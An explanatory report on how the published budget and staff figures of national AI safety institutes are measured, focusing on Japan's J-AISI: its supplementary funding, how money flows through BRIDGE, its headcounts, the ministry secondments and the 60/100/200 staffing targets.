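# Budgets and staff of the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, compared with those of the UK, the US and Canada

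## The five institutes and what their published figures measure

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies advanced AI systems, tests them for dangerous capabilities and shares the results with its government. The United Kingdom announced the first one in October 2023, and the United States followed within a week. Japan, South Korea and Canada set up theirs during 2024. Ministries, newspapers and the institutes have published many budget and staff figures, but these rarely measure the same thing. A budget figure may be the amount a ministry requested or the amount promised over five years, and a staff figure may include everyone on the staff list or only the engineers.

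### Origins, hosts and names

Japan founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, after the G7 countries agreed on common principles for AI in the Hiroshima AI Process. Slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) list three roles: supporting the government with studies, evaluation methods and standards, acting as the national hub for AI safety, and working with institutes abroad. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part. The secretariat sits inside IPA, a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. According to its own overview, IPA has changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency. Documents from July 2026 use both names, the new one in J-AISI's slides and the old one in OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an entry in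 a database of national AI policies.

South Korea launched the Korea AI Safety Institute in November 2024 as a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The unit tests AI systems for risks, develops safety technology and supports policymaking. It opened before it had its own legal basis. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which provides for an AI safety institute, on 26 December 2024, and the act took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD database entry *인공지능안전연구소* (the institute's Korean name).

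The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce, which the OECD dates to April 2023. On 2 November 2023 the science secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a more permanent body without regulatory powers. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the taskforce's work on AI in public services and on the country's own AI capabilities stayed with DSIT's policy teams, so the money once promised to the taskforce should not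 all be counted as the institute's. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and introduced a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

The US Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and standards. On 3 June 2025, the department announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI stayed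 within NIST, and the department directed it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assess foreign systems.

The US centre was renamed for the second time in the autumn of 2026. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still called the centre CAISI in August, while CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the present name on 12 October. NIST's page under that name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as the 2025 version.

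Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes a dedicated office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. The office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, while two other bodies run the research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds projects that outside scientists propose, and the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out projects that the government specifies. The institute still had the same name in December 2026, when Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported new research money for it. Its abbreviation is also CAISI, so a headline or budget line about "CAISI" from between June 2025 and the autumn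 of 2026 can refer to either the Canadian or the US institute.

### What a host can pay for

All five institutes are parts of larger organisations. Japan, Korea and the United States placed theirs in existing agencies or laboratories, and the UK and Canada placed theirs in ministries. This affects every budget figure, because a host can cover expenses that an independent body would have to pay itself, such as salaries of permanent employees, office space, computer networks, lawyers, and payroll and procurement staff. If the host pays for these from its general budget, they do not appear in the institute's budget. Two institutes with equal published budgets may therefore have quite different resources.

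Japan's funding system makes it hard to trace what a single unit within an agency spends. A ministry pays an agency like IPA an operating grant, a general subsidy that the agency divides among its units. The total is public, but each unit's share is public only if the agency publishes a breakdown.

The head of NIST was also acting director of the US centre in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, so the centre's own allocation may not include any of that salary. In Canada, overlap with other bodies is part of the institute's design. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, says the institute relies on existing resources and partnerships, and mentions 13 projects at the National Research Council. A scientist there can work on one of these projects for months without joining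 the office in ISED.

An institute's budget can also include money for people who are not on its staff. In Canada, for example, the grants that CIFAR distributes support university researchers. Dividing the Canadian budget by the number of officials in ISED would therefore give a very high sum per head that would not reflect either group's pay.

### Why two correct budget figures can differ

Public money goes through several stages, each with its own figure. First, a ministry or a president requests a sum. The legislature then votes an appropriation, the legal permission to spend, which may be larger or smaller than the request or may not come at all. Japanese ministries send their requests to the Ministry of Finance around the end of August for a fiscal year that begins the following April. A newspaper report from September and a ministry document from April can thus give different sums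 for the same institute and year, and both can be correct. After the vote, an agency with many units allocates part of its appropriation to each. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the US centre "is allocated" US$10 million a year, which may differ from what it actually spends.

The initial budget is the one voted before the fiscal year starts. A government can add a supplementary budget during the year, and Japan's usually does so in the autumn or winter. Supplementary money often pays for one-off purposes such as equipment or a survey, and it does not recur automatically. Any account of what an institute could spend should include it, but a reader who treats the combined total as typical will see a cut the next year even if the initial budget is unchanged. An institute that gets extra money shortly before the year ends may also spend most of it the following year.

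Multi-year commitments cause the largest errors, because a total over several years makes a better headline than an annual sum. Canada promised C$50 million over five years in its launch release, an average of C$10 million (about US$7.2 million) a year. That average is only an approximation, because new offices tend to spend less at first, while they recruit and negotiate agreements. Without a year-by-year schedule, nobody can tell how much the institute received in 2025.

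Project funding also makes budgets harder to compare. The C$2 million that Canada's AI minister announced in December 2026 is for cybersecurity research, and is neither that year's budget nor a permanent increase. ISED mentions a C$1 million partnership with the UK institute, signed in July 2025, for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. If both countries include this money in their AI safety totals, adding those totals will count it twice.

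Finally, a budget is what an institute plans to spend, and actual spending can differ when hiring takes longer than expected, a supplier delivers late, or a contract signed in one year falls due in the next. Spending is the better measure of the work done, but the figures come out months after the year ends, and a host's accounts may not show a small unit separately. For a young institute, the budget is often the only figure available.

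### Names, working time and posts

Staff figures vary for similar reasons. The simplest method is to count everyone on the list as one person, however little time they give to the institute, while a count in full-time equivalents adds up their working time.

Suppose a hypothetical institute lists 30 people. Fifteen work there full-time, and the other fifteen work there one day a week, or 20% of their time. The institute then has 15 + (15 × 0.2) = 18 full-time equivalents.

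The choice also affects any figure for budget per person. If the same institute has a budget of US$9 million, it has US$300,000 per person named or US$500,000 per full-time equivalent. Counting names for one country and full-time equivalents for another would therefore show a large difference between two identical institutes.

Part-time staff often hold concurrent posts, meaning they also have another job. J-AISI's slides, for example, list Akiko Murakami as both the institute's executive director and group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, a Japanese insurance group. She is one name on a staff list but probably less than one full-time equivalent. The slides do not show how she divides her time between the two jobs.

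In a secondment, a ministry, agency or company lends an employee for a fixed period, often full-time. The institute may count that person as a whole full-time equivalent while the lender keeps paying the salary, so the staff figure includes work that the institute's budget does not pay for. Transfers out of an institute also make staff figures harder to interpret. In October 2026, CNA relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House. Whether such people still count as the centre's staff depends on whether staff are counted by employer, workplace or supervisor.

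Some institutes publish only the number of technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build and run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises "over 100 technical staff" on its website. This figure excludes policy officials, managers, lawyers and administrators, so comparing it with another institute's total staff would make the UK institute look too small. Institutes also have no common definition of "technical", and may differ on whether to count a project manager with a computing degree.

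Finally, a government may announce how many people an institute will employ once recruitment is complete, and later articles sometimes report that target as its current staff. If the invented institute had permission to grow to 45 people, and 20 of its present 30 were technical staff, four correct figures for it could circulate at once: 45, 30, 20 and 18. Only the last would measure how much work its people can do now.

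### Fiscal years and exchange rates

The fiscal year begins in April in Japan, the UK and Canada, in January in Korea and in October in the United States. The US labels its fiscal year by the calendar year in which it ends, while Japan uses the calendar year in which it begins. The US and Japanese fiscal years labelled 2025 therefore overlap for only six months, from April to September 2025.

This report gives each budget first in its own currency. It converts budgets from all years into US dollars at each currency's average rate for 2025, as published in the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates*.

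| Country | Fiscal year | Months in fiscal 2025 | Average exchange rate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 April to 31 March | April 2025 to March 2026 | ¥149.5686 = US$1 |
| South Korea | 1 January to 31 December | January to December 2025 | ₩1,421.3963 = US$1 |
| UK | 1 April to 31 March | April 2025 to March 2026 (written 2025/26) | £1 = US$1.3192 |
| United States | 1 October to 30 September | October 2024 to September 2025 | – |
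| Canada | 1 April to 31 March | April 2025 to March 2026 (written 2025–26) | C$1.3973 = US$1 |

At these rates, ¥100 million is about US$0.67 million, ₩1 billion about US$0.70 million, £1 million about US$1.32 million and C$1 million about US$0.72 million.

Converting each year's budget at that year's exchange rate would make the dollar figures change with the currency. The average price of a dollar rose from ₩1,363 in 2024 to ₩1,421 in 2025, so a Korean budget that stayed the same in won would seem to shrink by about 4%. The pound rose against the dollar over the same period, so an unchanged British budget would seem to grow by about 3%. A fixed rate removes both effects, but it does not adjust for local pay and rents, so the same amount in dollars can employ more engineers in one country than in another.

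## How Japan's institute is funded

The clearest budget totals for J-AISI both come from supplementary budgets, with ¥380 million (US$2.5 million) for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion (US$58.8 million) for fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2025 total is about 23 times the fiscal 2024 total, but it includes money for another research organisation. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy across the Japanese ministries, gives both figures in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its draft plan of 7 April for strengthening the institute.

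Initial budgets are harder to trace, because any regular funding for the institute would be part of the operating grant that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays to IPA. The Cabinet Office's tables of AI spending for fiscal 2025 and 2026 give no separate amount for the institute either.

### The budgets from fiscal 2024 to 2027

Prime Minister Kishida called for the institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Ministries had already submitted their fiscal 2024 budget requests that August, so the institute cannot have had its own line in them. IPA probably covered the first costs from its general operating grant. Some of the institute's staff also held posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute, which presumably kept paying them.

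The ¥380 million came from the supplementary budget for the same year. This was the only budget figure the Cabinet Office entered for Japan when it compared J-AISI with the UK and US institutes in April 2026. That suggests the initial budgets had added little that officials could identify, though they may have added something.

The Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, a table of the main AI measures in the initial fiscal 2025 budget, names J-AISI as the central body for AI safety but gives no amount for it. The AI safety heading totals ¥600 million, of which three communications ministry projects account for ¥240 million. The other ¥360 million cannot be attributed to the institute, because the heading totals also cover AI projects that the Cabinet Office did not list and leave out sums that it could not separate from larger budgets.

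The large increase came with the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, after the cabinet adopted an economic package in November 2025. The ¥8.8 billion pays for test methods, guides, robot-safety research and preparations for a testbed. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), one of J-AISI's partner organisations, does the robot research under contract. The Cabinet Office did not publish AIST's share, so ¥8.8 billion is an upper limit on what J-AISI controls.

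Much of the ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025 pays for work in fiscal 2026. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for part of the programme, runs from January 2026 to March 2027, and 12 of those 15 months fall in fiscal 2026. A chart that put the whole amount in fiscal 2025 would therefore show the peak in activity too early.

The request for fiscal 2026 contains what looks like the first regular budget line for the institute's work. The Cabinet Office's table of AI requests for that year lists three projects and three amounts under the heading for the appropriate use of AI. If the amounts are in the same order as the projects, ¥680 million (US$4.5 million) was requested for a new project to help users keep AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) secure. J-AISI and "related bodies" were to do this work together, so the requested sum was not for the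 institute alone.

The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the corresponding table for the approved fiscal 2026 budget, has no line for the institute. Its heading for AI governance totals ¥1.1 billion, of which about ¥100 million is for research under Japan's AI law and about ¥800 million is for an education ministry project on generative AI. That leaves roughly ¥200 million, or at most about ¥350 million after allowing for rounding, which is too little for the full ¥680 million request. Some of the money could still be in a larger budget line that the Cabinet Office left out of its totals because it could not isolate the AI spending.

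More likely, the government had already paid for the work from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. METI described its January 2026 plan as bringing the institute's expansion forward, and the plan includes guides and security tools for AI agents, almost the same subject as the ¥680 million request. The education ministry's project seems to have been funded the same way. The ministry requested ¥2.79 billion for fiscal 2026 and got about ¥0.8 billion in the initial budget, but the Cabinet Office's table of AI measures in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget appears to list another ¥4.69 billion for the project.

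The Cabinet Office's budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (August 2026), has no line for J-AISI in its chapter on science and innovation, which covers AI policy. The chapter does include a new ¥100.9 billion item for "vertical AI", meaning AI systems built for one field such as medicine or manufacturing. Part of this would pay for safety and risk assessments of high-performance AI. J-AISI is an obvious candidate for that work, but the Cabinet Office did not name a recipient or an amount for the assessments.

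METI's own request may include more money for the institute. Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reported on 20 August that the ministry would ask for ¥7.7268 trillion, about two and a half times as much as before. This total covers everything the ministry funds and does not show how much is for the institute.

| Fiscal year | Instrument | Amount for the institute | What the source counts | Source |
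|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Initial budget | – | – | – |
| 2024 | Supplementary budget | ¥380 million (US$2.5 million) | The institute's budget | Cabinet Office, April 2026 |
| 2025 | Initial budget | – | Names the institute without an amount | Cabinet Office, fiscal 2025 budget table |
| 2025 | Supplementary budget | Up to ¥8.8 billion (US$58.8 million) | All money for strengthening the institute, including AIST's part | Cabinet Office, April 2026 |
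| 2026 | Request | Up to ¥680 million (US$4.5 million) | Apparently a joint project with related bodies | Cabinet Office, fiscal 2026 request table |
| 2026 | Initial budget | – | No line for the institute | Cabinet Office, fiscal 2026 budget table |
| 2027 | Cabinet Office request | – | No line for the institute in the science and innovation chapter | Cabinet Office, August 2026 |
| 2027 | METI request | – | Ministry total of ¥7.7268 trillion | Jiji Press |

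A dash means there is no separate amount to enter, not that the institute received or requested nothing. The rows don't add up to a meaningful total, because the ¥680 million was only a request and its subject overlaps with work the ¥8.8 billion pays for.

### From the Cabinet Office to IPA

IPA belongs to METI's side of the government, yet at least part of the institute's supplementary money starts in the Cabinet Office's budget. It travels through BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that helps ministries turn research results into products and services. METI's plan sets out the route for the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget:

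1. The Cabinet Office holds the money for BRIDGE and transfers the institute's part to METI. The Japanese term for this step, 移替え, means moving an approved budget from one ministry's account to another's.
2. METI pays the money to IPA as an operating grant.
3. IPA, through the institute, hires companies to carry out surveys and build tools and datasets.

IPA can normally divide its operating grant as it sees fit, but METI had already committed this money to two projects, one on AI agents and one on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing AI systems). The plan also specifies what the institute must deliver, including one guide and three datasets. Although the payment is formally a general subsidy, it works more like project funding, and IPA could hardly use it to build a permanent research team on an unrelated subject.

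The same money can appear in several accounts. The Cabinet Office counts it as part of its science budget, METI records it as a transfer, IPA records it as a grant from METI, and the companies record it as revenue. Anyone who adds the Cabinet Office's contribution to METI's grant may therefore count the same money twice.

METI's plan contains no total in yen, so it can't be used to work out how much of the ¥8.8 billion takes this route. The Cabinet Office also did not say whether the previous year's ¥380 million came through BRIDGE or directly from METI.

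### Shares of larger budget lines

Japanese budget tables often mark an amount with 内数, which means that the project receives an unstated part of the sum. The Cabinet Office's supplementary budget table appears to use the mark for J-AISI, because the first project listed under AI governance is the "drastic" strengthening of the institute and the first amount listed is a share of ¥34.1 billion (US$228 million). Without the mark, the institute's funding would look almost four times as large as the ¥8.8 billion total.

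The ¥34.1 billion appears three times in the same table. Judging by the order of the entries, six projects share it, including a trial of generative AI at regional banks, the development of shipbuilding robots and safety tests for self-driving cars. Adding up the three mentions would give ¥102.3 billion, three times the actual amount in the budget line.

The two figures for the institute are compatible, because ¥8.8 billion would be about a quarter of ¥34.1 billion. The Cabinet Office called the ¥8.8 billion a combined total, and its uses resemble three separate projects in the table: strengthening the institute, safety rules for robots and other physical AI, and a survey for a physical AI testbed. The total is therefore probably a sum of several shares, although neither document shows the calculation.

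Citing a share of a larger budget line can also mislead when nothing links that line to the institute. The initial budget for fiscal 2025 includes a share of ¥38 billion for AI work under BRIDGE and SIP, a larger research programme of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office listed this under research and development, not under AI safety, and did not connect it with J-AISI. BRIDGE was later used for the institute, but that is not evidence that the institute received any of this earlier money.

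The fiscal 2027 request offers J-AISI, which depends on BRIDGE, no larger pool of money than before unless it gets some of the vertical AI funding. The line that funds SIP and BRIDGE would grow from ¥59.5 billion to ¥166.0 billion, but ¥106.6 billion of the Cabinet Office's request belongs to a new quota for investment, and almost all of that is the vertical AI item. The rest is ¥59.45 billion, exactly as much as in fiscal 2026.

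Of all these amounts, the ¥380 million is the closest to a budget for the institute alone, and it is also the oldest.

### Why one-off money makes permanent hiring difficult

A supplementary budget provides money only once, but a permanent employee costs money every year, often for decades. If IPA had hired 20 engineers for the institute at a hypothetical cost of ¥15 million each per year (¥300 million in total), the ¥380 million would have covered them for about 15 months. IPA would then have needed more supplementary money, a larger operating grant or cuts in its other units.

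At the same rate, ¥8.8 billion would pay the 20 engineers for 29 years, but IPA cannot use it as a long-term salary fund because much of the money is for outside contracts and METI's schedule for its share of the money ends in March 2027. This gives IPA good reason to offer fixed-term contracts, borrow staff from ministries or buy the work from companies.

In its April 2026 assessment, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the research staff and resources to build its own evaluation tools. The institute relied on results from partner laboratories and had recently begun to outsource work to companies. The Cabinet Office blamed a general shortage of people and money, so the role of supplementary budgets is an inference. A small initial budget could have had the same effect.

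The institute also needs staff to spend one-off money. The Cabinet Office planned to ask other ministries for 13 officials, for one or two years each, partly to carry out the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. Three of them were to work on management tasks such as accounts, contracts and personnel. These officials help the institute spend the money on time, but it loses their experience when they return to their ministries.

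Supplementary money has been too unpredictable for planning J-AISI's payroll. The institute received it two years in a row, so IPA might reasonably have expected a third payment, but the first two differed by a factor of 23.

This way of funding the institute may be ending. According to Jiji Press, Prime Minister Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets, so METI's request for fiscal 2027 includes costs that it would usually have left for later in the year. The institute could get a steadier income if its work is among those costs, but otherwise it could lose its main known source of money without a replacement.

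### The proposal for joint supervision and stable grants

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed a remedy on 19 December 2025. *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal by the party's subcommittee on AI and web3, first asks the government to use the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to expand the institute. It then calls for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervising ministry for the institute's work. The Cabinet Office and METI would both pay stable operating grants, partly so that the institute could have full-time staff on site.

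The Cabinet Office already transfers money for particular projects. Under the proposal, it would also share formal responsibility for the institute and support its regular operation. J-AISI would then have a second ministry to argue for it in each year's budget negotiations. Shared responsibility also fits the institute's work, which covers health, transport, education and defence as well as industry.

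Joint supervision would not guarantee the money, however, because the government sets operating grants every year and can cut them. The grants would also go to IPA, which has other units to pay for, so the institute would need a protected share or at least a published breakdown. Since METI and the Digital Agency already supervise IPA, a third supervisor could slow decisions.

Recruitment also depends on pay. The LDP separately asked for the institute to have the power to hire experts from Japan and abroad on flexible salaries above civil service levels. Without that power, a stable grant might pay for more posts that the institute could not fill.

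The change needs new legislation because IPA is a statutory agency and the law determines which ministers supervise it. The Cabinet Office acknowledged this in April 2026 and wrote that the government needed to examine both joint supervision and stable funding, aiming to do so by the end of spring. It did not commit to adopting the proposal. Takaichi had ordered a major expansion of the institute on the day the LDP published its proposal, but the Cabinet Office's excerpts from her instructions mention only staffing, not supervision or grants.

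The LDP repeated its request on 19 May 2026. Its AI policy recommendations, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, urged the Cabinet Office to work with METI and other ministries on the December measures, including a secure financial base. The passage does not mention joint supervision by name. Elsewhere the party proposed at least doubling the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office and considering a gradual merger of its functions with the Digital Agency's. Such a merger could achieve some of what joint supervision was meant to, since the Digital Agency already helps to supervise IPA.

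Parliament was then considering changes to the law that governs IPA. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the amending law, the aim is to make government data easier for businesses to use, and the statement of purpose does not mention J-AISI. The amendment is therefore not evidence that the Cabinet Office has become a joint supervisor.

The Cabinet Office's August 2026 budget request suggests that it does not plan to pay a regular grant as a joint supervisor from April 2027. It would normally have asked for the money in that request, but its chapter on science and innovation includes no such grant. The Cabinet Office did ask for ¥449 million, up from ¥91 million, for its AI strategy committee and related research. The listed purposes include reviewing the AI law and strengthening the system for making AI policy. The review could lead to joint supervision, but the request does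 not mention that possibility.

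## Who works at Japan's institute

J-AISI had about 30 people in early 2026, about 20 of them full-time. The Cabinet Office's draft plan of 7 April 2026 gives the most precise total, 31. This includes IPA and RIKEN staff who hold concurrent posts at the institute, so J-AISI has less working time than 31 full-time staff would provide.

### Staff counts from December 2025 to April 2026

The Cabinet Office had used the figure of 31 in January in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a paper on how to respond to the LDP's proposals. The April table repeats the January entry for Japan, so the figure was more than two months old by then and probably excludes anyone who joined in February or March.

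J-AISI published three counts of its own over the same winter. Its *AISI採用、出向ガイド* of 26 December 2025, a guide for job applicants and for companies that might lend staff, listed 35 people, 20 of them full-time. (The fact sheet with these numbers is dated 26 December 2026, evidently a misprint.) A month later, its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), a set of slides for a government meeting, listed 20 dedicated staff and just over 30 people including those with concurrent posts at IPA. Its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), reported about 30 full-time and part-time staff as of March.

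| Date | Total | Full-time | What the total includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | 35 | 20 | All staff | J-AISI, recruitment guide |
| 22 January 2026 | Just over 30 | 20 "dedicated" | Concurrent posts at IPA | J-AISI, slides |
| January 2026 | 31 | – | Concurrent posts of IPA and RIKEN staff | Cabinet Office |
| March 2026 | About 30 | – | Full-time and part-time staff | J-AISI, annual report |
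| 7 April 2026 | 31 | – | Concurrent posts of IPA and RIKEN staff | Cabinet Office |

The difference between 35 and 31 does not necessarily mean that four people left. For example, the higher figure may include outside experts whom J-AISI pays by the hour. The counts also cover too short a period to show how the institute grew during its first two years.

None of these sources gives full-time equivalents. The recruitment guide lists part-time secondments of two or three days a week, and people with a main job elsewhere may work at the institute only one day. If every part-time worker worked one to three days a week, the 11 part-time workers in the total of 31 would add 2.2 to 6.6 full-time equivalents to the 20 full-time staff, and the 15 in the total of 35 would add 3 to 9. J-AISI would then have had roughly 22 to 29 full-time equivalents.

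J-AISI's slides of 1 July 2026 give its new structure and leadership but no staff total, so they do not show how many of the people it hoped to recruit that spring had joined.

### Teams and leaders

In December 2025, J-AISI had 35 people, including managers and part-time staff, divided among seven teams. The teams covered strategy and planning, guidelines, technology, practical use of AI, security, international work and standards.

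Two of the seven teams had duties that included testing AI systems. The technology team was to set up a test environment and run benchmarks, and the security team was to check AI systems for weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The others mainly wrote guidance, organised working groups with companies, followed international standards and dealt with ministries or foreign institutes. J-AISI did not publish the size of each team, so the number of people who tested models is unknown. It was probably well below 20, because the full-time staff also had to cover the other five teams.

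According to its recruitment guide, J-AISI wanted AI developers, researchers and people with experience in security or evaluation for its technology team, and ministry secondees, former officials and consultants for strategy and planning. All applicants needed some technical knowledge and enough English to read comfortably, with a suggested TOEIC score of at least 730.

The annual report lists six teams in March 2026. J-AISI no longer had a separate international team by then, and its strategy and planning team handled general international coordination. By July, J-AISI had merged its teams into three groups: strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. The new names suggest a stronger focus on testing, but J-AISI may have reorganized without hiring any more engineers.

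Two of the three people who led the institute in December 2025 worked there part-time. The executive director also worked for Sompo, and one deputy also headed IPA's digital infrastructure centre. The other deputy worked only for J-AISI. The July slides list a third deputy and a senior official for strategy and governance, but do not show how much time either gives to the institute.

Working across several organisations creates difficulties beyond the hours staff spend elsewhere. In its annual report, J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and says that different information policies and several layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A researcher with posts at both RIKEN and J-AISI, for instance, may have to follow two sets of rules for handling the same confidential test results.

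### Loans from ministries and companies

Three ministries or agencies had lent staff to J-AISI by January 2026, and the institute wanted all those involved in its work to do the same. Their names are not in the slides. The twelve participating ministries and agencies can also contribute through committee membership or concurrent posts, so a ministry that appears on the institute's organisation chart may not have lent it any staff.

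Companies can lend staff under a contract with IPA. According to the recruitment guide, IPA pays the company a salary set by IPA's rules. Lent staff usually work full-time, with one day a month back at their company to report and to hear what it needs. Highly specialised staff can work two or three days a week instead.

Because of these payments, a company secondee costs IPA money, unlike a secondee whose usual employer covers the whole salary. If an engineer normally earns more than IPA's rate, either the company makes up the difference or the engineer takes a pay cut. The company also cannot bid for J-AISI contracts on work its employee handles there, though it can bid for the institute's other contracts.

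### The request for 13 officials

In January 2026, J-AISI wanted about 25 secondees from ministries, including administrative staff from public agencies, to help it reach 60 people. The Cabinet Office's plan of 7 April included only 13 posts, and that number was still under negotiation. The Cabinet Office had been asking ministries to send people since mid-February, and some had already made contact after the LDP published its proposals.

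The secondments were to begin between April and about July 2026 and last for one or two years. The Cabinet Office would accept officials of any rank who could do the work, but it designed the posts for assistant directors and section chiefs. These are middle-ranking officials who draft documents, prepare budgets and negotiate with other offices.

| Posts | Work | Would they test models? |
|---|---|---|
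| 3 | Planning, accounts, contracts, personnel, internal rules, and relations with ministries and companies | No |
| 1 | Cooperation with foreign institutes | No |
| 5 | Safety evaluation guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education; data quality; AI certification | Probably not, though they would help decide what others test |
| 3 | AI security and national security | Possibly |
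| 1 | Surveys of AI use, including improper development and use | No |

The Cabinet Office did not name the ministries it asked or those that agreed. Neither the plan nor J-AISI's July slides confirm that the health and education ministries sent anyone, though the five posts on guidelines make them obvious candidates.

No post on the list explicitly includes running tests on AI models. The description of the three security posts is broad enough to cover testing, but these officials might equally spend their time sharing information with the police and the defence ministry. So at most three of the 13 would be likely to test models, and possibly none.

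The Cabinet Office expected J-AISI to fill that gap by recruiting technical staff directly, and wrote in April that the institute was hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers. J-AISI did not expect secondees to fill it. Its January slides list three tasks for them: coordinating with Japanese ministries, dealing with foreign governments, and handling public-sector rules on budgets and procurement.

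If all 13 officials came and nobody left, J-AISI's staff would grow by 42%, from 31 to 44. Its capacity to test models might hardly change, though the officials could help indirectly by handling contracts and meetings that would otherwise take up the engineers' time.

### Targets of 60, 100 and 200 people

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on 12 December that a draft of the national AI plan called for doubling the institute's staff "immediately", from roughly 30. The cabinet kept the doubling in the plan it adopted on 23 December.

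Between those dates, on 19 December, the LDP called for 60 people as a first step and named the UK institute as the model for both the number and the quality of staff. The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people, "on a par with Britain", by bringing in staff from all ministries, industry and universities. The Cabinet Office's excerpts from her instructions include no deadline.

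J-AISI's target is lower than Takaichi's, although J-AISI also cites the UK. The January slides propose 60 people first and then about 100, which J-AISI describes as comparable to the British level. J-AISI and the prime minister may have been counting different groups. The Cabinet Office's comparison gives the UK institute more than 200 people, about 90 of them specialists, so a target of 100 would be close to the number of specialists, and a target of 200 would be close to the whole staff. J-AISI does not explain its figure, and it may have thought 200 unrealistic.

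The Cabinet Office's April roadmap gives the same staffing figures as J-AISI, 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. It sets no date for reaching the prime minister's target of 200. On this schedule, J-AISI would be only halfway to the target when fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029, more than three years after she set it.

The targets also do not specify how many of these people must work full-time. J-AISI's slides compare the 60 with a present total of just over 30 that includes concurrent posts. The institute could therefore reach 60 by adding 30 people from other organisations for one day a week each. That would add six full-time equivalents, compared with 30 if it hired full-time staff. The LDP asked for full-time staff on site but did not say how many.

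J-AISI would need 29 more people than the Cabinet Office counted in April to reach 60 by the end of March 2027. The 13 secondees would leave 16 to find elsewhere, plus replacements for anyone who leaves. The secondees arrive by July 2026 for no more than two years, so they will have returned to their ministries by July 2028, eight months before the deadline for reaching 100. Growing from 60 to 100 would therefore take 53 new people, 40 to expand and 13 to replace the secondees, even if everyone else stayed.

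### Pay and contracts

J-AISI blames its recruitment problems on a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, made worse by limits on civil service pay. In January 2026, after the LDP called for higher, more flexible salaries, the Cabinet Office asked METI and IPA, which formally employs J-AISI's staff, to adjust the pay system and related rules.

On 3 March, IPA adopted a rule that sets seven salary grades for J-AISI specialists, from ¥9 million (US$60,000) to ¥20.55 million (US$137,000) a year. IPA's president can agree a different amount in special circumstances. Specialists must have advanced knowledge of AI and take on some management responsibility, so the rule suits a senior researcher who leads a project better than a young engineer who only writes test software.

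IPA's ordinary pay scale for full-time staff on fixed-term contracts, as amended in August 2026, is much lower than the specialists' scale. It runs from ¥261,000 to ¥675,000 a month, or about ¥3.1 million to ¥8.1 million a year before allowances. The actual gap is smaller because ordinary staff can also receive overtime pay and a special allowance, which are not among the specialists' listed allowances. IPA's president can also make exceptions to the ordinary scale.

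Since 2021, IPA's general rule for specialists has allowed it to hire experts for up to five years, on nearly the same terms of appointment as the March rule. The March rule gives J-AISI a separate category and pay scale, and it gives IPA the flexibility that the LDP wanted. That alone does not mean J-AISI's specialists earn more than IPA's other experts. Whether they earn more than civil servants depends on their grade and on which officials they are compared with.

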